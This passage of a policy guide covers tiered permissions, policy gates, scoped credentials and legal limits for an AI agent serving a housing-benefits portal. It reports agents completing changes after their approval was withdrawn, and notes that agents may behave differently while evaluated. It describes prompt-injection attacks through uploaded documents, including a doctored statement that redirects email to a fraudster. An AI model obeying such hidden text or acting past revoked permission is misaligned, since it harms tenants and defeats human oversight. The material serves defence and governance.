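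Volume raises the tier for two reasons. First, more actions produce more errors. An agent with a 1% error rate that makes five address changes a day will get about one wrong every 20 days, which a clerk can deal with. At 500 changes a day, it will get about five wrong every day. Second, many small actions can add up to a forbidden one. The agent that changed 200 addresses in one block over a weekend used 200 separate Tier 2 calls to carry out a bulk change, which is a Tier 4 action. Software that checks each call in isolation would allow this.

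The count therefore has to run across conversations and should group calls by what they share, such as a building or a source document. After the first few changes from one block in a day, the rest could go to Tier 3, where a clerk would see the pattern at once. The right threshold depends on the office's normal traffic, because dozens of people do move to the same address in a week when a new block of flats opens.

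Uploaded text can also raise an action's tier. Once the agent has read an outside document, an address change in the same session moves up to Tier 3, because a hidden instruction in the document may have prompted it. Reading public guidance stays in its original tier, because an attacker would gain nothing by triggering it.

### May the agent send a confirmation by itself?

The placement of the template confirmation has the least support in the published guidance. IMDA lists "sending communications" among irreversible actions that may need a human checkpoint, next to permanently deleting data and making payments. The Government of Canada includes sending among the changes that need a review step unless the impact is "demonstrably low" and the action is "trivially reversible". An email confirming an address change may have a low impact, but nobody can recall it. WA Government lets bounded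 actions run without case-by-case approval only if they are reversible. Read literally, all three would put the template confirmation in Tier 3.

The argument for Tier 2 is that irreversibility matters only in proportion to the harm that can't be undone. If the wording is fixed and the message goes to the person whose record it describes, the worst likely outcome is a confusing email. Staff can't undo that email, but they can correct it with a second one, which is called a compensating action. If each message needed approval, a clerk handling 400 confirmations a day at 30 seconds each would spend over three hours approving identical messages, and tenants would hear later about changes to their records, including mistaken ones.

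This argument fails if the template includes too much detail. Suppose the woman who moved to Mill Lane has left a violent partner who still knows her email password. If the confirmation included her new address, he could find out where she lives, and a second email could not undo that. The template should state only that her details have changed and that she can sign in to see them. The software should not fill the template's blanks with anything the model wrote, and it should take the recipient's email address from the record, never from the conversation. If the email address on the record changed recently, a clerk should check the confirmation before it is sent.

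With those limits, it fits better in Tier 2. IMDA presents its list as examples for organisations to consider, so this placement doesn't break a rule. But it departs from the plain wording of the Canadian guide, and a Canadian department would need to justify that in writing.

### Widening the agent's permissions

The tier table shows where an action belongs once the agent has proved reliable at it. A new action should start one tier higher. The housing assistant would first propose address changes for a clerk to approve, and the office would count how many the clerk had to correct. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends increasing access gradually in this way, with continuous evaluation to decide when to widen or reduce it. It doesn't specify a number of trials, but the office can calculate one with simple statistics.

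If the agent's true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest error rate consistent with an error-free record is the p that makes this chance 5%. That rate is roughly 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

| Clean trials | Error rate the record still allows | Errors in 10,000 actions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
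| 300 | about 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 10 |

So 300 trials without a mistake are compatible with 100 wrong addresses a year in an office that handles 10,000 moves. At that volume, the office would collect 300 trials in 11 days and 3,000 in almost four months. If one mistake occurs, the office needs about 4,750 trials in total, rather than 3,000, to keep the bound at 0.1%.

These figures hold only if trials resemble live work and don't depend on one another. Two hundred letters from the same housing association, for example, are closer to one trial than to 200. The method also doesn't measure the risk from attackers, who choose their inputs to cause a failure. Test results may overstate how well the agent performs, since the six agencies warn that agents built on language models may change their behaviour while someone is evaluating them. Real requests make better trials than invented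 ones, provided that a clerk really checks each of the agent's proposals.

A clean record lowers the estimated likelihood of an error but not its effect. After 3,000 correct changes of bank details, a mistake would still send someone's rent to a stranger, so changing bank details stays in Tier 3. The office could reconsider if it changed the action itself, for example by continuing to pay into the old account for a week after a request and notifying the tenant at contact details it held before the request. A mistake could then be reversed during that week. Actions in Tier 4 stay there regardless of trial results.

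It also makes sense to widen only one thing at a time. When Singapore's government technology agency introduced coding agents in October 2025, it began with its own staff, on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. IMDA reports that the second phase extends the agents to developers in other agencies and later to contractors. A housing office could begin with single tenants who have one open case and add joint tenancies later. If it added joint tenancies and a new model in the same week, it wouldn't know which had caused a rise in errors.

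The agencies say that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. Digital NSW wants the owner to lock the limits so that the agent can't change them.

### Taking permissions away

Demotion should be much quicker than promotion, because keeping a safe action under supervision for an extra week takes only some clerical time. One serious event is enough to demote an action. If the housing assistant changes a record that belongs to someone other than the signed-in person, or an action turns out to have an unlisted side effect, the action should go back to Tier 3 that day, without waiting for anyone to find the cause.

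Minor errors need a threshold for returning an action to clerk approval. Suppose the office let the agent change addresses alone because it believed the error rate was at most 0.1%. At that rate, two or more errors in a given run of 200 changes would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. If they occur, the belief was probably wrong or something has changed, and a clerk should resume approving address changes.

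Changes to the system can also invalidate an action's tier, even if no error has appeared. WA Government requires a new assessment when the data, model, tools, autonomy, users or consequences change materially. IMDA adds shifts in the surrounding business and new legal requirements, and suggests a light review for a small edit to the instructions and a full one for a new model. The 3,000 clean trials tested a particular model working with particular software. When the supplier replaces the model, those results are weak evidence about the new one, and the office should start the trials again. The office should be just as cautious when the old case system's screens are updated.

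The Government of Canada wants an agent paused, reassigned or deactivated when its accountable owner leaves, unless somebody else has explicitly taken over. Without an owner, nobody is responsible for reading the error counts.

### Should the agent handle personal data at all?

All of this assumes that the housing assistant is allowed to see a tenant's record, but the six agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Their case is strong, because a disclosure can't be undone and prompt injection has no reliable cure. The agencies also point out that reducing or eliminating a repetitive process may carry less risk than giving it to an agent. For example, a simple online form for address changes would serve most people who move.

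A Singaporean trial gives them some support. Google and several government bodies tested agents that operate a computer as a person would. In one task, helping people apply for social assistance, testers checked whether the agent left out personal details that the application didn't need. According to IMDA, it included them in a significant number of cases, even with no attacker involved. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes assumed it had to pass on all the information it had. However, IMDA's summary doesn't give the rate, and the agent could use a browser freely, unlike a portal agent with a few fixed tools.

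A portal agent needs access to personal data to be more than a chatbot. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* predicts that agents will improve responsiveness and consistency, particularly in high-volume public services, but warns of new failure modes. The World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, rates 70 government functions and finds that half combine significant potential with manageable complexity. It lists eligibility assessment and benefit calculation among the workflows that agents can span. But these ratings are made in advance and cover whole functions, so an authority can't use them to decide which tool calls to allow. Benefit calculation, for example, includes both harmless lookups and decisions that can ruin a household's finances.

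The agencies' document is also less strict than the word "only" suggests. It recommends human approval for high-impact actions, which an agent limited to low-risk tasks would never take. Its conclusion advises organisations to start with low-risk tasks, keep assessing the agent, and put containment ahead of efficiency until security practices mature. WA Government, which cites this guidance as its model, adopted the less strict approach of starting with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and expanding after monitoring, testing and a review of the risk. Its scheme allows projects to use sensitive data but places them in the High tier, which requires prior approval, independent assurance and continuous monitoring.

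Part of the dispute disappears if the model receives less data. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose payroll agent appears among IMDA's case studies, keeps salaries and account numbers in a separate protected environment. The agent receives only reference numbers and coded reasons for any problem, so an attacker can't extract salaries from its text. The housing assistant could handle the Mill Lane address change similarly. The woman has typed the new address herself, so the tool need only return "case found, email verified" instead of her whole file. This doesn't work for every request. For example, the agent needs the figures to explain why her payment fell by £40.

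For that kind of question, an exception to the agencies' advice is reasonable if the software opens only the signed-in person's own file and the session provides no way to send free text to an outsider. An authority should make the exception openly. It could follow WA Government's rule for exceptions, which requires that the accountable owner accept the risk in writing, the approval have an end date, and other controls make up for the missing one.

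## How are the tiers enforced when the agent acts?

A tier takes effect only when software applies it to the agent's calls. The easiest approach is to write the tiers into the standing instructions that the housing assistant's model receives with every request, such as "never end a payment" or "always ask a clerk before changing bank details". The model would follow these instructions most of the time, but they only influence which calls it produces, so they are not permissions. If the model produces a forbidden call anyway, the old case system will carry it out like any other.

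### Instructions and permissions

Web developers met a similar problem in the 2000s. Attackers typed database commands into online forms, and the database ran them because the website had pasted the user's text into its own command. Developers solved this by setting the structure of the command first and then inserting the user's text purely as a value. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* why this solution does not carry over to language models. Ordinary language lacks the kind of grammar that lets a program separate commands from data in a database language, and models learn in training to follow instructions wherever they appear.

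Developers can train a model to ignore suspicious instructions, or filter the text before the model reads it. Both reduce the number of successful attacks, but neither guarantees an upper limit. Narisetty and colleagues cite a test of twelve published defences of this kind, most of which had originally been reported to allow almost no successful attacks. Attackers who knew how each defence worked got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, working as a coding agent. An adaptive attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the success rate after a hundred would be about 99%.

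The instructions are worth keeping, since a well-instructed agent proposes fewer calls that the office has to stop, but something else has to authorise the agent's actions. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) describe open-source software for running agents in which the model proposes an action and the program hosting the model decides whether to authorise it. They claim that this makes an agent easier for people to inspect and govern, but they do not claim a formal guarantee of safety.

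### A bank change at the policy gate

The policy gate is ordinary software that sits between the model and its tools and allows, holds or refuses each tool call. Suppose the woman who moved to Mill Lane switches banks three months later. She signs in, types her new account number and asks the housing assistant to have her support paid into that account. The model produces a call to the "change bank details" tool with her case number and the new account number, and the call goes to the gate.

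The gate first identifies the user from the portal's login session, never from the conversation, where anyone can give a false identity. It then checks whether this person may use the case in the call, which establishes for whom the agent is acting. Next it checks that the tool is on the housing assistant's list and that the account number has the right number of digits. The tier table puts the call in Tier 3, which requires prior human approval. No one has approved the call yet, so the gate holds it. The gate stores the case number and account number unchanged and puts them in a clerk's queue, and the agent tells the woman that her request is waiting for a member of staff. Her support keeps going to the old account in the meantime.

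The whole rule fits in a few lines:

```
decide(call, session, credential):

    if the credential has expired,
       or names another agent, person or task:      return REFUSE
    if call.tool is not on this agent's list:       return REFUSE
    if a parameter is missing, extra or malformed:  return REFUSE
    if call.case is not open to session.person:     return REFUSE

    tier = tier_table(call.tool, call.field, call.new_value)
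    tier = raise_if_needed(tier, uploads read in this session,
                           earlier calls, similar calls today)

    if tier is 0, 1 or 2:                           return ALLOW
    if tier is 3:
        if a current approval names this exact call: return ALLOW
        otherwise:                                  return HOLD

    return REFUSE
```

The last line blocks Tier 4 calls and any call the table doesn't list. If someone connects a tool without assigning it a tier, the agent can't use it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a research gate built on the same principle. The gate applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one, and blocks any call that no rule covers.

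The answers depend on the parameters as much as on the tool, as these invented calls from the woman's session show.

| Tool call | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read her own record | Allow | Tier 1, and the case is hers |
| Change the bank details on her case | Hold | Tier 3, with no approval yet |
| The same call after a clerk has approved it | Allow | The approval names this case and this account number |
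| The same call with one digit changed | Hold | The approval does not cover the new number |
| Change the address on a neighbour's case | Refuse | She has no right to use that case |
| End the payment on her own case | Refuse | Tier 4 |

When the gate in *Progent* refuses a call, it can end the session, ask the user what to do or return an error message. By default it returns a message with the reason, so that the agent can finish the rest of the task. A housing office should keep these messages vague about other people. If the gate returned "no such case" for some case numbers and "not your case" for others, a neighbour could use the difference to find out who claims housing support.

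Narisetty and colleagues trace this kind of gate to a 1972 study for the US Air Force, which set three conditions. The gate must check every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to verify. The housing office would fail the first condition if its RPA bot also took jobs from a shared folder that the agent could write to. The gate would be much harder to verify if it were a language model, because hidden text that misleads the agent may mislead a second model too. The Australian Signals Directorate does recommend a secondary agent that compares new tasks with policy before they run. This can be a useful extra check, as long as the secondary agent can add refusals but not overrule the gate's.

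The gate also has to check permissions again on every call. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a support agent receives broad access at start-up and then relies on stored "allow" decisions. An attacker takes over a connected scheduling component, uses the stored decisions to reach account functions, and then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

### Whose authority the agent uses

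The gate can identify who is making a call only if each caller has a separate account. The Australian Government's addendum on agentic AI requires agencies to give each agent a unique identity with its own credentials, and to prevent agents from assigning themselves access. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends a register of approved agents. Systems should reject any agent or key that is not on it, and staff should regularly compare the register with the agents that are actually running. With separate accounts, the housing office's log would show that the housing assistant changed a specific field on behalf of a specific tenant. At present it shows only the shared service account.

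An identity of its own doesn't entitle the agent to use all its access for everybody. The man who asked for his former partner's new address got it because the agent had wider access than he did. The remedy is to give the agent only the permissions that three sets have in common:

permitted calls = A ∩ P ∩ T

Here A is what the agent's own account may do, P is what the person it acts for may do, and T is what the present task needs. The former partner's record may be in A, but it is not in P, so the call fails however the man words his request. For an advice worker whose authorisation the portal has checked, P would include the tenant's case. T matters most when staff use the assistant. A clerk may be entitled to open 10,000 cases, so P hardly restricts the agent, but T limits it to the one case the clerk is working on.

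The same rule applies if the agent passes work to another agent. The second agent can receive part of the first agent's permissions but never more. The Australian Signals Directorate would forbid agents to change their own privileges. It would let them delegate privileges without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.

The systems that receive the agent's calls enforce these limits by checking a short-lived credential. When the woman's task begins, a credential service checks her login and issues this credential, a signed digital key that names the agent, the woman, her case, the permitted tool and an expiry time, perhaps five minutes later. Each receiving system verifies the signature and rejects the call if any of these details doesn't match. The gate keeps the key and attaches it to calls after the model has produced them. Because the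 key never appears in the model's text, a hidden instruction can't get the agent to email it to anyone.

A thief who copies the key can use it for five minutes on one case, whereas a service account password that staff change every 90 days would work for up to three months on all of them. Expiry doesn't protect against an instruction that takes effect inside the woman's own session, because the agent is then using a valid key. Keys also expire before held calls are approved, since a clerk may need two days to reach the bank change. The credential service should therefore issue a new key after the approval. A key that lasts two days would be easier to set up, but a thief could then use it for that long.

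### Locks on the tools themselves

A mistake in the gate would expose everything behind it, so each tool needs its own limits. For retrieval, the limit belongs in the database. Many databases offer row-level security, which adds a condition to every query so that it returns only the rows a given user may see. If the housing assistant requests every case in Mill Lane, the database adds the condition "and the claimant is the signed-in person", which the model can't remove, and returns one case. The office can also restrict the columns, since an address change doesn't require anyone's payment history. The Australian Signals Directorate cites a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings as a typical case of overly broad permissions, and row-level limits are the standard fix.

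RPA is harder, because the screens of the old case system check only the service account's password and then accept any change to any case. The scope check has to happen before the bot touches the screens. A wrapper is a small program that encloses one RPA routine and offers the agent a single narrow function. For a change of bank details it could work like this:

1. It verifies the credential and takes the case number from there, so the model can't supply a different one.
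2. It opens the case and compares the name and number on the screen with those in the credential.
3. It checks that the account on file is still the one the clerk saw when approving the change.
4. It types the new account number, confirms that the approval still stands, and saves.
5. It reopens the case and reads the field back.

If an unexpected window appears during the routine, the wrapper stops and passes the case to staff. Under this rule, the address script that put a tenant's next payment on hold would have stopped at the warning.

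The Australian Government recommends giving each tool clear permissions and execution limits, and letting agents reach tools only through approved interfaces. A wrapper adds both to software that lacks them. It works only while it is the agent's only way into the software, so the office should change the service account's password when it installs the wrapper and give the new one only to the wrapper. The office should also not build a wrapper for ending a payment, so that if an agent got such a call past the gate, no tool could carry it out.

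An email tool can enforce most of its limits by leaving out parameters. The tool for template confirmations needs only the template's name. It takes the case from the credential and has no field for an address, a subject line or free text, so hidden instructions can't change the recipient or add text. For letters to landlords, the safest arrangement is draft-only mode, in which the agent can save a letter but has no function for sending it, and a clerk sends it from the clerk's own account. The mail server can also restrict the assistant's account to verified addresses on file. That would block an email to the fraudster's address on the doctored rent statement even if the gate and the email tool had both failed.

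### When an approval goes stale

While the change to her bank details waits in the queue, the woman might phone to cancel it or report that someone has stolen her password. If the gate confirms the approval at 12:00 and the bot saves the change at 12:05, a cancellation at 12:02 comes too late to stop it.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorization, which checks authority at the moment a system makes a change permanent. The evidence that deployed products need this comes from 17 security advisories for three agent products, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. These advisories are public notices of flaws that the vendors have since fixed. In 12 of them, the approval never covered what the agent did. Cursor, for example, showed users a command to approve but hid some of its arguments. In the other five, the approval still applied after the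 facts behind it had changed. OpenClaw, for example, would run a script that a user had approved even if someone had rewritten it since.

Under Santos-Grueiro's rule, a change may go ahead only with one complete and current justification. This must include a live approval that matches the change exactly, and the facts the approval relied on must still hold. Any earlier steps must be complete, and the route by which the change arrives must not have been cancelled. All the evidence must belong to the same approval. For example, one clerk approves the new bank account on Monday. On Tuesday, the office adds a joint tenant to the case, and a second clerk approves the same bank change for the updated case but then withdraws the approval. Only Monday's approval is still live, and only Tuesday's matches the current case. Software that checked separately for a live approval and for an approval matching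 the current case would find both, although no live approval covers the current case.

In one experiment, agents fixed old bugs in software and published the result. After an agent had read the approval to publish to the production system, the release service withdrew that approval without notifying the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each made four such runs. When the service checked only that the target was unchanged, it applied all 12 revoked production writes. When it also checked the approval at the moment of writing, it applied none of them, and it still applied all 12 writes in matching runs where the approval remained valid. After the refusals, the agents published to a separately approved test area in 11 runs, as their instructions allowed, and stopped in one. Two weaker models rarely finished the task, so their runs provide little evidence.

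The zero follows from the design, since a service that requires a live approval can't apply a write without one. The agents' behavior when nothing stopped them is more informative. Santos-Grueiro also ran 18 office-style tasks in which the owner withdrew approval or changed a relevant fact partway through, with 36 runs per model under each condition.

| Unauthorised completions out of 36 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
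|---|---|---|
| No signal of the change | 25 | 30 |
| A status tool the agent could consult | 2 | 22 |
| A notice sent to the agent | 1 | 0 |

Both models usually complied once they learned they had lost permission, but Sonnet seldom used the status tool to check. A notice can also arrive after the agent's last check, so the system that saves the change still has to make the final one. In three customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark, including an address change, all five models tested made changes after losing permission. Four did so in every task and the fifth in one. The benchmark's scorer gave these runs full marks because it checked only the final database, so success rates would not reveal the problem.

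Compared with a simpler program that made the same checks, Santos-Grueiro's software added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the authorisation step, and on average less than 1 millisecond to a complete path of 47 to 57 milliseconds. These figures measure the delay added by the general-purpose design, not the delay from checking itself. The difference hardly matters for a portal, because an RPA bot needs seconds to work through its screens.

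Santos-Grueiro states several limits. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, and the studies don't estimate how often such failures happen in general. The office-style tasks were synthetic, and the mixing of two approvals appears only in purpose-built cases. The method protects only facts listed in the policy and only changes that pass through the protected system, and it can't take back information that has already leaked. Long outages and heavy sustained traffic remain untested.

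Commit-time authorization requires the check and the save to happen as one indivisible step, which isn't possible in the old case system because only an RPA bot can operate it. The wrapper can confirm the approval just before it presses save, which reduces the gap between check and save from days to perhaps a second. Santos-Grueiro's method for approvals and records in separate systems leaves a similar gap. The approval service issues a single-use reservation with an expiry time, and withdrawing the approval may have no effect until that time has passed. For one bank change, a gap of a second is tolerable if staff know that a cancellation within it may fail and check the record afterwards.

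### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

The gate stops calls that exceed the agent's permissions, but a hidden instruction can still influence which permitted calls the agent makes. Several research systems try to prevent this by deciding what the task needs before the agent reads anything untrusted. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the basic arrangement, in which a trusted planner turns the user's request into a fixed list of tool calls and outputs, and a monitor allows or denies each call the model makes. If a tenant writes "here is my rent statement", the plan contains reading the file and adding it to the case. It does not contain a search for every tenant in the street, so the monitor denies that call even if the file contains a hidden instruction to make it.

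*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes CaMeL, a 2025 defence that uses the trusted request to determine the order of steps and where data may go. CaMeL also labels each value with its origin and permitted recipients, and checks these labels before a tool uses the value.

*Progent* limits which tool calls an agent can make. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules for that task, such as "send messages only to this recipient", and may propose new rules as the work goes on. A separate program uses formal logic to check whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. If they would, someone must approve the change.

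*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives permissions only from the authenticated request and compares them with the concrete effects of each call just before it runs. It also traces whether the values in a call came from an untrusted source.

Researchers have tested all three on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work and 629 attack cases.

| Defence | Who tested it, on which model | Successful attacks, without and with the defence | Completed tasks, without and with the defence |
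|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Its developers, o3 | None with it, within the attacks it covers | 84% and 77% |
| CaMeL | Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% and 36% | 74% and 57% |
| Progent | Shi and colleagues, GPT-4o | 39.9% and 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent | Narisetty and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% and 4.2% | 45% and 27% |
| PACE | Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% and 8% | 74% and 72% |

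The rows are not a ranking. Li and colleagues report the worst group of attacks for each model, which produces higher figures than an average would, and they ran the rival defences themselves. Their result for CaMeL is far worse than its developers' own, but the two studies used different models and set-ups, so the gap could have several causes. The table shows that a defence that barely reduces performance in its developers' tests can reduce it substantially in someone else's. CaMeL also uses about 2.8 times as much text processing as an undefended agent. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company and have not had their paper peer-reviewed, found that *Progent* needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. They used a small model both to act as the agent and to write the rules, which probably made the loss of completed tasks larger.

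PACE has the best recent figures, but they have limitations. In the full test on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark, the task completion rate with PACE was within about three percentage points of the undefended agent's, but on a smaller selection of the same benchmark it fell from 67% to 33%. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, 31% of the strengthened attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna still succeeded, down from about half. In a small test with an attacker who adapted to PACE, none of 30 attacks succeeded, compared with 21 without the defence, but with so few cases the true success rate could be as high as 11%. The mathematical guarantees apply to a stricter version of PACE than the one tested. The tested version can restore a call that one of its checks has blocked. PACE can also fail to trace text that an attacker has paraphrased and side effects that no tool description mentions.

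A housing portal can enforce rules without running a language model at the gate. *Progent* needs a model to write its rules because its users may ask for anything. The housing assistant has only about half a dozen kinds of task, so staff can write and test the rules in advance. The results from Shi and colleagues suggest that this would provide most of the benefit. Their initial rules, which the model wrote from the user's request alone, cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 2.5%, and later updates to the rules lowered the rate to 1.0%.

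### A permitted action for the wrong reason

Suppose the woman had typed "please use the address in the attached letter". A plan fixed in advance would restrict the agent to one address change on her own case, but the new address would still come from the letter. If a fraudster had altered the letter, the call reaching the gate would still have the right person, the right case and a valid address. Because the session includes an upload, the call would move up to Tier 3 and a clerk would review it, but the clerk would see the same altered letter.

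*APEX* (2026), which proposes another defence at the point of action, does not protect against such cases. In its example, a user asks an agent to answer an email using the contents of the thread, but an attacker controls what the reply will contain. The user has authorised both the reply and its source, so the agent breaks no permission rule. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within what the task requires, such as a seller tricking an agent into preferring one of several valid products. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks that must act on untrusted content the deepest open problem in the field. The usual answer is to ask the user to confirm, but the attacker can deceive the user too, and repeated requests wear the user out.

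Some tasks leak information even when the agent does them correctly. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* considers an agent that answers meeting requests. Anyone who sends a genuine request learns something about when the user is free, so an attacker gains nothing from a hidden instruction that reveals only the same information. An office that finds even this leakage unacceptable has to change the task, because a stricter gate would also block genuine requests.

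A gate that checks tool calls also doesn't check what the agent says. Hidden text in an upload might lead the housing assistant to tell the woman that her claim is at risk and that she should phone a number belonging to the fraudster. The agent makes no tool call, because the woman phones the number herself. The portal can remove phone numbers and links that are not on an approved list from every reply, but it can't filter out bad advice in plain words.

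Honest mistakes pass through in the same way. When the housing assistant entered the 200 temporary addresses too early, every tenant had signed in and every case belonged to the person asking, so the calls passed the permission checks, though rules on uploads and volume might have held them. Each call contained a case number, a field and a new value, which is not enough to tell whether the tenant has moved yet.

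## Which actions need a human decision, and does approval work?

The housing assistant changed 200 addresses too early, although a careful reader of the housing association's letter could have seen that the tenants were not moving until December. The usual safeguard against such errors is to have a person approve the action before the agent takes it, and Tier 3 relies on this. The protection this gives depends on who the person is, what they can see, and how many requests they have already approved that day.

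### Confirming, approving and deciding

A tenant can confirm her own request. The assistant shows "Change your address to 14 Mill Lane from today?" and she presses yes or no. She knows best what she meant, so this is a good way to catch misreadings, and the words "from today" would have alerted many of the 200 households. It does little to prevent fraud, because a thief who has her password will also press yes. Her confirmation also doesn't settle whether the data processing is lawful. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, does not consider a user's instruction to an agent a lawful basis for all the processing that may follow.

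An official who approves an action checks whether one specific change should go ahead. When the change is to a tenant's bank details, for example, the clerk compares the new account with the tenant's evidence but doesn't reconsider whether the tenant should get housing support.

An official who makes a decision, such as whether a household still qualifies, has the bigger job of weighing the facts, applying the rules and answering for the result. The official needs the whole file and the freedom to reach a different conclusion from the software's.

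Offices can easily confuse approving an action with deciding on it. Suppose the assistant works out that a household no longer qualifies for a payment, drafts the letter and queues it for approval. The clerk who presses "approve" may think she is checking a letter, when in practice the software has decided to end the payment.

### What the law reserves for people

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. A housing authority would normally need such a law, because consent means little when someone's rent depends on it. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) points out that an organisation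 relying on an exception must still provide safeguards.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decisions and for telling drivers too little about profiling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software suspended drivers whom it suspected of fraud or who had low ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. No human assessed the cases. Uber has appealed. Routine human approval would probably not have helped, since National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* considers routinely approving a system's recommendation unlikely to be enough.

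The UK had the same rule until 5 February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with a more permissive one, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Software may now take most significant decisions alone if the organisation provides the safeguards in the UK GDPR's chapter on the *Rights of the data subject*: it must inform people about the decisions, let them make representations, give them access to human intervention and let them contest the outcome. A solely automated decision based even partly on sensitive data, such as health information, still needs explicit consent or, for a public body, both a law that requires or authorises it and a substantial public interest. Housing files often contain medical evidence, for instance to justify an extra bedroom, so this restriction would apply to many of the assistant's cases.

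The new rules apply to decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". Under the draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026), an office can't easily avoid them by adding a clerk at the end of the process. The reviewer must understand the system's logic and limits, take the relevant data into account, and have the authority to change the outcome. Spot checks don't count, because the reviewer must do this for every decision before it takes effect.

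The same draft gives approving or refusing housing support as an example of a decision with legal effect, so ending a payment clearly qualifies. Copying a tenant's new address into her case probably isn't a "decision", since the ICO reserves the word for outcomes that involve some evaluation of personal information. The ICO lists an automatic freeze on a bank account because of suspected fraud as a decision that can be significant. If the housing office automatically suspended someone's rent whenever a change of bank details looked suspicious, that safety measure could also be a significant automated decision. Holding the change and continuing to pay the old account avoids the problem, unless the tenant has closed that account.

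Agents make these rules harder to apply because one request can involve many small choices. An agent might decide which documents to read, what to summarise and which rule applies before a clerk sees anything. In a call for evidence that opened on 8 October 2026, the ICO told organisations to assess the whole workflow and warned that human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions is not necessarily meaningful. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026) expects the resulting guidance in spring 2027. A statutory code on AI and automated decisions is unlikely to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

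Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to assess a system before using it and assign it one of four impact levels. At Levels I and II, where the effects are minor or moderate and usually reversible, software may make decisions without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, where the effects are serious and hard to reverse, a human must make the final decision. The directive also covers systems that only support an official's decision, so a department can't avoid it by having an agent recommend decisions instead of making them. The Government of Canada tells anyone considering an agent to check whether the directive applies.

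The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Such a system can be high-risk even if an official formally makes the final decision. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its output, to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly.

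These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. An authority in the EU can't wait until then to sort out its reviews, because Article 22 already applies. A housing assistant that only records changes of address may fall outside the high-risk class, since the Act exempts some narrow procedural tasks. If the same assistant starts estimating whether people qualify, the exemption would probably no longer apply.

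### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a benefits agency removes human checks. The welfare agency, Centrelink, paid benefits according to the income people reported each fortnight, while the tax office had records of their income for the whole year. Staff used to investigate when the two disagreed, for example by asking employers for payslips. From 2015 the government automated this work. If a person did not explain the difference, the software divided their annual income by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight.

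Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost his job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. His A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the full year, so the software would treat him as having failed to report A$13,000 of income while on benefits. It would send him a debt notice, and he would have to find old payslips to prove it wrong. The number of interventions rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

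In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated in this way had no legal basis. The Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021 and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected around A$751 million of it. The settlement included A$112 million in compensation, on top of refunds and cancelled debts. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

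Robodebt used fixed-rule software and no AI. The averaging was unlawful, so a clerk who checked only that the software had divided by 26 correctly would have approved almost every debt. The case therefore doesn't quite show that a human should approve every automated decision, though it is often cited as proof of that. The old process had protected people because staff collected evidence that the computer didn't have. A clerk who sees only the housing assistant's summary has no such evidence and would miss any error the summary repeats.

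### What people do when an agent keeps asking

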